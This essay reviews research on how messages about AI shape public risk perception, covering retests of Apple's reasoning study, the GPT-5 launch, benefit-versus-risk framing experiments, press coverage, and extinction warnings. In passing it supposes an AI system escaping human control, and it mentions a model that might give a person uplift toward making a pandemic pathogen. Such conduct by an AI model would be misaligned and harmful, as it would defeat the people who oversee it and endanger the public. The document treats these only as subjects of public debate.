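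Retests by other researchers found that Apple's team was largely right about the Tower of Hanoi and wrong about the larger river crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that length was not a problem, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, it easily handled 100 pairs in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few routes work. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), another retest of the Tower of Hanoi, gave models 30,000 tokens and found that no answers were cut off, so token limits were not the main cause of failure there either. Neither result is strong evidence about reasoning in general, and Apple's team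 itself called its puzzles a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

That qualification got little attention. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* stressed the collapse on complex tasks and raised doubts about whether AI reasoning could scale. Critics then treated the paper as definitive evidence that the models cannot reason at all. The title made this easy, because someone who knew only the words "the illusion of thinking" would not guess that reasoning models had beaten plain ones on puzzles of medium difficulty.

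### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had likened it to having a PhD-level adviser on any topic. The launch went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and the new one had technical bugs. Futurism reported that users soon noticed it could not count the r's in "raspberry". Calcalist quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who found the improvements "much more marginal than I thought", and the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called GPT-5 "just the latest incremental advance". In the *New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport extended these doubts to the whole field in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* *New Scientist* reported that progress seemed to be slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

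*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, objects that these comparisons were inconsistent, because people compared GPT-5 with rival models that were a few months old but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. On some tests, GPT-5 also could not gain as many points as GPT-4 had, because GPT-4's scores were already high. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0, GPT-4 scored 67 percent and GPT-5 scored 93.4 percent, which means GPT-5 made only a fifth as many errors as GPT-4.

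A better measure comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of programming tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. The figure was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete describes this as a slight slowdown, because the figure grew 33-fold between the first two models and 27-fold between the last two. But GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the doubling time shortened a little, from about 6.7 months to 6.1.

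Selective quotation can reinforce the impression that AI has stalled. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications more than on "abstract ideas like AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It left out his next sentence, which described the technology as "still proceeding very rapidly", and restored the rest of the quote after he complained. By then, many readers had presumably seen an expert on AI progress apparently agreeing that progress had become a side issue.

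### From a weak release to no risk

People who find GPT-5 disappointing usually go on to conclude that progress is slowing, then that human-level AI must be far away, then that the people who warned about it were wrong, and finally that there is little to worry about. Futurism linked the modest gains to experts revising their predictions of a rogue AI, and a White House adviser declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong two days after the launch. The Conversation's *GPT-5* (2025) was reassuring in a milder way. It suggested that the release might mark a turn away from ever more complicated models and toward AI that people can control with rigorous engineering.

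Disappointment with a new model doesn't show that AI has stalled, because it depends on what people expected as well as on what the model can do. A company can make a real advance and still disappoint people if it promised too much or released the improvements one at a time. OpenAI had already announced a much stronger reasoning model in December 2024, which, according to Obsolete, would have better deserved the name GPT-5. When improvements arrive gradually, each launch looks like a small step even if the total gain over two years is large. *Notes and Updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses disappointment but still warns that a small step up from GPT-4 would not imply a stall.

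Even a fair verdict of "disappointing" should move a forecast only so far. Take the citizen who gave AI a 0.6 chance of being able to do most office work within ten years. Companies release weak products in fields that are advancing too, so suppose the chance of a disappointing release is 0.5 if AI is on its way to that ability and 0.8 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate:

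(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.48

Her estimate of the chance of mass unemployment falls from 0.14 to 0.12. For the news to lower her belief in AI capability to 0.2, a weak release would have to be six times as likely if AI falls short as if it does not. Few people who follow the industry would accept that ratio for a single launch.

Some risks also grow without any impressive release. When OpenAI published a model whose weights anyone could download, it judged that the model might "marginally increase biological capabilities". Obsolete warns that a series of such marginal steps could end in a model able to guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen, with no single step alarming enough to make news. A botched launch is also evidence about how carefully a company works. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* describes a loss of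 faith in OpenAI's promises and concludes that Congress should hold AI companies legally accountable for hype. It adds that if the skeptics turn out to be wrong, a company that could not manage a product launch would be even more alarming.

### Slow change without indifference

A more careful version of the argument does not depend on any particular model release. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Institute essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society at about the pace of earlier general technologies such as electricity. Laboratories can improve their methods quickly, but companies still have to build useful products, and hospitals, courts and factories then have to reorganize their work around them. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative effects will happen "over decades". He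 and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, does not conclude that governments can relax. The essay covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). For catastrophic risks, they favor resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them whatever their source. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a policy goal in its own right. They oppose drastic action premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent machines, such as keeping powerful AI in very few hands, because they think it would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

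*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but argues that it doesn't follow that AI resembles past technologies. Its writer thinks some of the essay's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, that AI is unusual and so nobody should slow down the work of defending against it. The disagreement is about what happens after the gradual early years, so evidence of slow adoption today can't settle it.

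The essay's label, "normal," is a bigger problem for public understanding than its argument. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, says the argument does not weigh against laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. It also says the word "normal" is likely to be misread. A voter who sees only the phrase could easily think AI needs no special attention, which is nearly the opposite of the essay's call to build resilience.

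### How the claims have held up

Predictions of where AI progress would stop have held up poorly, while complaints that AI is unreliable have held up fairly well. The clearest test of the predictions about progress is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules, the goal and a plan by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best AI models scored under 1 percent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

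Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

ARC Prize had made its own skeptical prediction that AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than people do. It had measured how many actions people need by testing about 500 members of the public. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

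The gap between the two setups gave skeptics a new argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9 percent to the harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory. This is a reasonable objection to treating the score as proof of human-level AI. ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is, since its games have fixed rules and clear endings that the real world lacks. But the objection doesn't support the claim that AI has stalled, because even the lower score is more than 60 times what any leading model scored in March.

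Apple's broader suggestion about barriers to reasoning has also held up poorly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues note in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that AI has since performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a student programming contest and helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Apple's narrower finding, that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long puzzles when they had to work without tools, is still true of those models.

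The same paper contains the best current evidence for skeptics. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped the questions into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The team then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8 percent of sets. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would do so on only 61 percent of sets, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

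How the team chose its questions affects how people should interpret results like these. It started with social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes, and it kept only questions on which a failure would seem absurd and which at least one model in a trial panel had already failed. The result is a collection of questions like the raspberry problem, which overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Four people who each answered the first question of every set were right 90.8 percent of the time.

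Reliability matters more in paid work than in puzzles. Kelly and colleagues argue that for many automated, urgent or critical tasks, people can rely on a model only if they are confident that it will not fail. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, but it is poor support for the idea that AI is too weak to threaten jobs, because a company could have a model do the work of several people and keep one person to check it.

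### What experiments can say about the message

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether hearing "AI is overhyped" lowers people's sense of risk, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true. The closest is a study of forecast dates by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group read no forecast.

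In Menon and Zhang's study, forecasts with nearer dates did not generally raise worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not measurably change policy preferences. According to UC Merced's press release on the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang think readers may have found that date more believable than an imminent upheaval.

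These results rule out large effects better than small ones. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. That is about a sixth of a point on a five-point question where answers typically vary by about a point, and the study would probably have missed a smaller shift.

The 2060 forecast left people more worried than no forecast at all, which is awkward for skeptics who say "not for decades". But the study is only a partial substitute for a test of the "overhyped" claim. All three forecasts predicted job-threatening AI, and none suggested that AI works badly or has stopped improving. The dates also barely shifted people's expectations of when jobs would disappear, so the study can't show how worry changes when people come to think AI is less capable. Its questions were about jobs,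 so it also couldn't detect a rise in concern about unreliable AI making decisions.

Reassuring information has reduced worry in a related case, the effect of automation on jobs. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most people they surveyed in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. Randomly chosen participants who read scientific information about the likely effects on jobs became less concerned, though their response depended on their prior beliefs. This information was about employment, so someone could accept all of it and still expect very capable machines.

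The public's starting views have probably changed little since. In a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action. A proper test of the "overhyped" claim would show one group from such a population evidence that AI makes mistakes and another group evidence that progress has slowed, because the two could easily have opposite effects. Researchers would then ask both groups what they expect AI to be able to do before asking what they fear.

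## Messages that promise benefits and breakthroughs

Researchers have run more experiments on promises about AI than on doubts about it, usually comparing messages about benefits with messages about risks. Under the simple model, hype could lower worry by making AI seem benign or raise it by making AI seem powerful, especially among people who already expect AI to do harm.

In the survey of Americans, Germans and Italians discussed in the last section, 66 percent of the comparison group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24 percent expected it to increase them (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*). A promise that AI will transform the economy could easily frighten an audience like that.

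### Promises against warnings

An early test took place in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and is now mainly of historical interest. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. One group also read that some say AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" message). Another read that some say AI could "spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" message). A third group read both messages and a fourth read neither.

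On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.50 after no sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. Only the difference between the progress and Pandora's box sentences was statistically significant. Pictures affected support only in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the progress sentence with pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among people who saw the Pandora's box sentence with pictures of killer AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

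Later experiments used longer texts and found larger effects. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment published the following year in Science Communication. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". Others read an article of similar length about risks in the same areas of life. For example, the first article described personalized lessons, while the second described pupils who never learn to write. A comparison group read only a definition of AI.

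Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The benefit article raised the average rating by 0.40, and the risk article lowered it by 0.80. The benefit article also raised ratings of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks by 0.24, while the risk article lowered them by 0.67. The published text gives the same two numbers for support for developing AI, which may be a mistake. The risk article also reduced trust in science, but the benefit article did not change it.

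Battiston and colleagues had some participants read a statement by an invented politician, who promised either higher productivity and new jobs or protection from worse conditions and fewer jobs. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. A balanced statement that combined the promises with the warnings raised it by 4.0, so the warnings evidently had more effect than the promises.

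The optimistic statement reduced the demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic about AI. About two months later, the team surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how messages about AI's environmental effects changed the opinions of 2,142 American participants. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent in combination with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. On a scale from −100 to +100, people who read neither text rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average. The benefit text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the risk text lowered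 it by 29.4. Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

| Type of message | What people were rating | Effect of benefit message | Effect of risk message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, 2020 | Support for AI, 0 to 4 | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Mock news article, 2024 | AI's effect on daily life, 1 to 7 | +0.40 | −0.80 |
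| Politician's statement, 2024 | Whether politicians should intervene | −2.6 points | +6.7 points |
| Text on energy, 2025 | AI's effect on the environment, −100 to +100 | +20.5 | −29.4 |

In the three recent experiments, benefit messages moved the main answers roughly 40 to 70 percent as far as risk messages did. One explanation is negativity bias, the tendency of bad news to affect people more than good news. *The guarded engagement loop* cites this bias as a reason why risks stand out even when coverage of AI is neutral on average.

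But each experiment compared only two particular texts, and a promise and a warning can't be made equally forceful. A comparison to Ireland's electricity use is more vivid than a figure of 8 percent by 2050. The energy texts also differed in scope, because the benefits came from using AI to manage buildings while the costs came from AI in general. The difference in scope may explain why only the risk text made readers more negative about AI's effect on humanity (−10.5 points).

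The benefit message worked better when a question closely matched its promise. The buildings text raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the risk text lowered it by 6.3. Readers of the buildings text also leaned more toward AI-enabled thermostats, while the risk text had no reliable effect on that choice. Brodeur and colleagues sum this up as "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". But people who had read about AI's electricity use planned to use chatbots less in the following months.

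Optimistic messages about AI have done little to weaken support for regulating it. The 2024 benefit article did not reduce support for federal regulation, although the risk article raised it by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. In the energy experiment, the benefit text lowered support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by a statistically insignificant 4.2 points out of a possible 200. The clearest sign of such an effect is the small drop of 2.6 percentage points after the optimistic politician's statement.

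### Calmer about AI, or more impressed by it?

These results mostly fit the affect heuristic, because people who read about benefits became more favorable toward AI. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) examined the feelings involved. In the study, 862 German adults read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk, and readers of the progress version trusted AI more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

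That figure applies only to people whose article described the chatbot in neutral terms. When the article emphasized the chatbot's warmth or precision, the progress version had almost no advantage over the risk version (0.03 points for warmth and −0.05 for precision, from the published estimates). Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that these details reassured people who had just read about risks and were redundant for those who had read about progress.

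In the second experiment, 868 people read about AI and labor shortages and then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject. The article's slant no longer had a reliable direct effect on trust in the chatbot. However, people who had read the progress version were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more. This indirect effect raised trust by only about 0.05 points, and hope played no measurable part in it. Every participant read one version or the other, so the difference in fear could come from the progress version calming people or the warning version frightening them.

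There is much less evidence on the other direction, in which hype makes AI seem powerful and therefore dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, came close to testing it. They asked participants what AI was capable of causing, and one group read headlines about its beneficial capabilities. But their article focuses on the headlines about existential risk and gives no separate estimate for those about benefits.

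Readers of the optimistic politician's statement became slightly more supportive of redistribution, by about as much as readers of the pessimistic one. Perhaps people who hear that AI will remake the economy want some protection, even when the speaker promises that all will go well. Or perhaps reading any text about AI increases support for policies of every kind.

Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and co-workers that comes closer to only showing people what AI can do. Workers watched a language model perform the task they did most often at work, which affected their support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. A product demonstration may therefore have political effects that a general promise of prosperity does not.

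None of these experiments has found that promising benefits makes people more worried about AI overall. But researchers wrote the benefit messages to sound pleasant, with promises of better diagnoses and efficient buildings. A chief executive who says AI will do most office work within a few years may also mean it as good news, but nobody has tested that kind of promise against a comparison group.

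### How much hype the press carries

How much these effects matter outside the laboratory depends on which messages people see. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analyzed 208 articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. They counted an article as using hype rhetoric if it contained grand expectations, such as comparisons of AI with electricity or fire.

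Few of the 208 articles promised benefits or breakthroughs. These promises usually took up a sentence or two and were connected to someone from the industry with a stake in the product. More articles expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, but most did neither. Journalists wrote largely about present uses of AI. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity.

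Cautious coverage was still fairly favorable. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of articles and costs in 37 percent. The balance differed between newspapers, with benefits dominating in 58 percent of the *Wall Street Journal*'s articles, 38 percent of the *New York Times*'s and 29 percent of the *Washington Post*'s. It differed even more with the people whom journalists quoted:

| Sources cited in the article | Number of articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
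|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the system, and they too tended to praise their own work. The table cannot show that the choice of sources caused the tone, because an article's topic may affect both. A report on a product launch, for example, will probably quote the developer and sound positive. Journalists also corrected for their sources to different degrees. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, costs dominated in 38 percent at the *New York Times* but only 7 percent at the *Wall Street Journal*.

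Three elite newspapers are a narrow sample, and Vicsek and colleagues accept that these newspapers may be more critical than other outlets. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* is a 2024 analysis of a much wider sample, 91,930 English-language articles, of which only 19.1 percent discussed negative impacts. Its search terms included "virtual reality", so some of the articles may have little to do with AI, and an article that omits risks is not necessarily hype.

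*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found the social progress frame in 55 percent of items in coverage from March to October 2020, and the Pandora's box frame in 33 percent. It draws on a "loudness hypothesis", which holds that the frame people meet more often tends to win. If promises were still 1.7 times as common as warnings, and each warning moved people 1.4 to 2.6 times as far as each promise, the two could roughly cancel out. This is a crude calculation that combines different years and outcomes, but it shows why the overall effect depends on both the number of messages and their strength.

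The biggest gap is that Vicsek and colleagues closely read only articles published before ChatGPT, and the number of articles about AI in the three newspapers surged in 2023. Their study is good evidence against the idea that the press had always hyped AI, but it provides little evidence about coverage since ChatGPT's release.

### The delayed cost of unmet promises

Sociologists who study technological expectations argue that a promise has effects before anyone knows whether it is true, because it attracts investors, researchers and officials. When the technology then falls short, people lower their expectations, and money and research may leave the field. AI has been through several such periods, called "AI winters".

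The best-known account is the consulting firm Gartner's Hype Cycle, in which a peak of excitement leads to a "trough of disillusionment" and then a "plateau of productivity". Vicsek and colleagues report that scholars have criticized it as a folk theory, since hype and disappointment can coexist or return several times. In the three newspapers, coverage of AI peaked in 2019, fell, and then surged far above the old peak.

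Hype that leads people to stop believing promises about AI may also lead them to stop believing warnings, because a prediction that AI will cure diseases and a prediction that it will escape human control both assume that it will become very capable. If broken promises lower people's belief in AI's capability, the effect should resemble that of the skeptical article in the earlier example, which made a citizen less worried about mass unemployment and more worried about wrongly refused welfare claims. Disappointment should therefore make warnings about powerful AI less convincing and warnings about unreliable AI more convincing.

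More than half of newspaper articles about AI in 2021 and 2022 mentioned its shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticize the ideas as unrealistic. Some journalists welcomed AI's slow progress because it preserved jobs. When GPT-5 disappointed them, some commentators similarly concluded that the warnings about AI had been wrong.

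These observations are about what journalists and commentators wrote. It is still a conjecture that broken promises make ordinary readers discount later warnings, and this could happen in two ways. Readers might conclude that AI is weak and discount warnings from anyone. Or they might conclude that AI companies exaggerate and discount the companies' warnings, but they could still believe an independent scientist. Brodeur and colleagues found little difference between messengers, but neither their scientist nor their journalist had a record of failed predictions.

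Disappointment may also wear off quickly. The newspaper sample ends in June 2022, and one of its last articles, in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that researchers thought it was time to reset expectations. ChatGPT came out five months later, and its users could see for themselves what it could do. People who hear a warning about a future system cannot check it this way, so they must rely more on the record of those who give it.

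## Messages that warn of catastrophe

Critics of catastrophe narratives often argue that talk of human extinction draws concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and disinformation. This claim is known as the *distraction hypothesis*. In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*.

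This worry predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one scholar said that popular books on superintelligence make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

Critics who call warnings of extinction a distraction sometimes mean that ordinary people worry less about bias or jobs after hearing them, and sometimes that officials, funders and journalists neglect those problems. Only the first claim is easy to test with a framing experiment.

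### Headlines about extinction

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, whose headlines about AI's benefits came up in the last section, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw either no headlines or five, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, with short lead texts. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

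In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each kind of harm. They then realized that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on each answer.

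| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
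| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*\* Statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.*

If the extinction headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last four rows would be negative. Only one is, and it just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment found a small rise on the same question. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than 0.2 on the ten-point scale is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the people in the second experiment were British, so a difference between the countries could still explain the negative result. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also came to think AI more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what distraction would cause.

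Concern about immediate harms was higher to begin with. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because human extinction should rate highest. The American voters Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed rated extinction as far more damaging. Perhaps many people in Hoes and Gilardi's samples did not take the extinction scenario literally.

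The headlines clearly made people think AI more likely to "cause or be capable of causing" a catastrophe, but it is hard to say why. People may now believe that AI will be more powerful, or that powerful AI will be more dangerous. Hou and colleagues' experiment points toward the second reading, because its danger packet did not change expectations about AI replacing workers. The effects are also modest, at about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

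People gave most of these ratings one at a time, so they could score bias and extinction equally high. It is harder to choose which of two problems a government should spend money on. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says carefully that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones. That summarizes the evidence better than the title of the research article, which is a flat claim that existential risk narratives do not distract.

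### Officials, funders and finite time

Freire and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but say questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

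Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the institutional version of the argument from the critics' articles and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It helps AI companies steer public discussion toward the future.
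- It leads politicians to write proposals for systems that do not exist yet.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

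These examples show that lawmakers kept working on present harms when talk of extinction was most prominent, but not how much more they would have done without it. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator who worries about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, which might do nothing to stop a system that escapes human control. They also accept that the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasized existential risk, though they think that natural for an international meeting. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so a critic might want an independent assessment. Settling the question would require comparing how hearing time, staff and grants changed in countries that took up extinction risk and in countries that did not.

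### An evening at Harvard

An hour of argument might have a larger effect than five headlines. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. After his 13-minute talk, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

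In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), the main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 audience members who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60 range to the next one up, so a few people moving up one range could shift it by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer as before.

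Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have understated what they knew before.

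The study had no comparison group that answered the same questions before and after a different talk. The audience had chosen to attend a lecture about extinction, and its views were already far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, while AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent to a similar question that did not ask them to assume companies would be unimpeded. About half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. They answered the second one in the room where Soares, a co-author of the study, had just made his case.

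Average confidence in the estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of genuine changes in belief, though a good speaker can make listeners more certain whether or not the argument is right. The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can alarm interested newcomers for at least a few minutes afterwards.

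### Worried people who stay at home

Many people already accept the warning without doing anything about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Among all respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

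Campaigners have therefore started to ask which warnings make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

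Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of six themes.

This method only ranks the messages. If the jobs message would lead 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, the extinction message would come last whether it led 25 to sign or none. Every group saw messages, so the test can't show whether any of them made people more willing to act. Participants also judged for themselves what would move them, which people often get wrong. In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

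A later British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, supports the low ranking of extinction. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, describes how the lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

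People may not be most likely to act on the harm that worries them most. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab found that people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, and the network therefore expects warfare to prompt the most protest. However, the trial's index ranked environmental harms highest.

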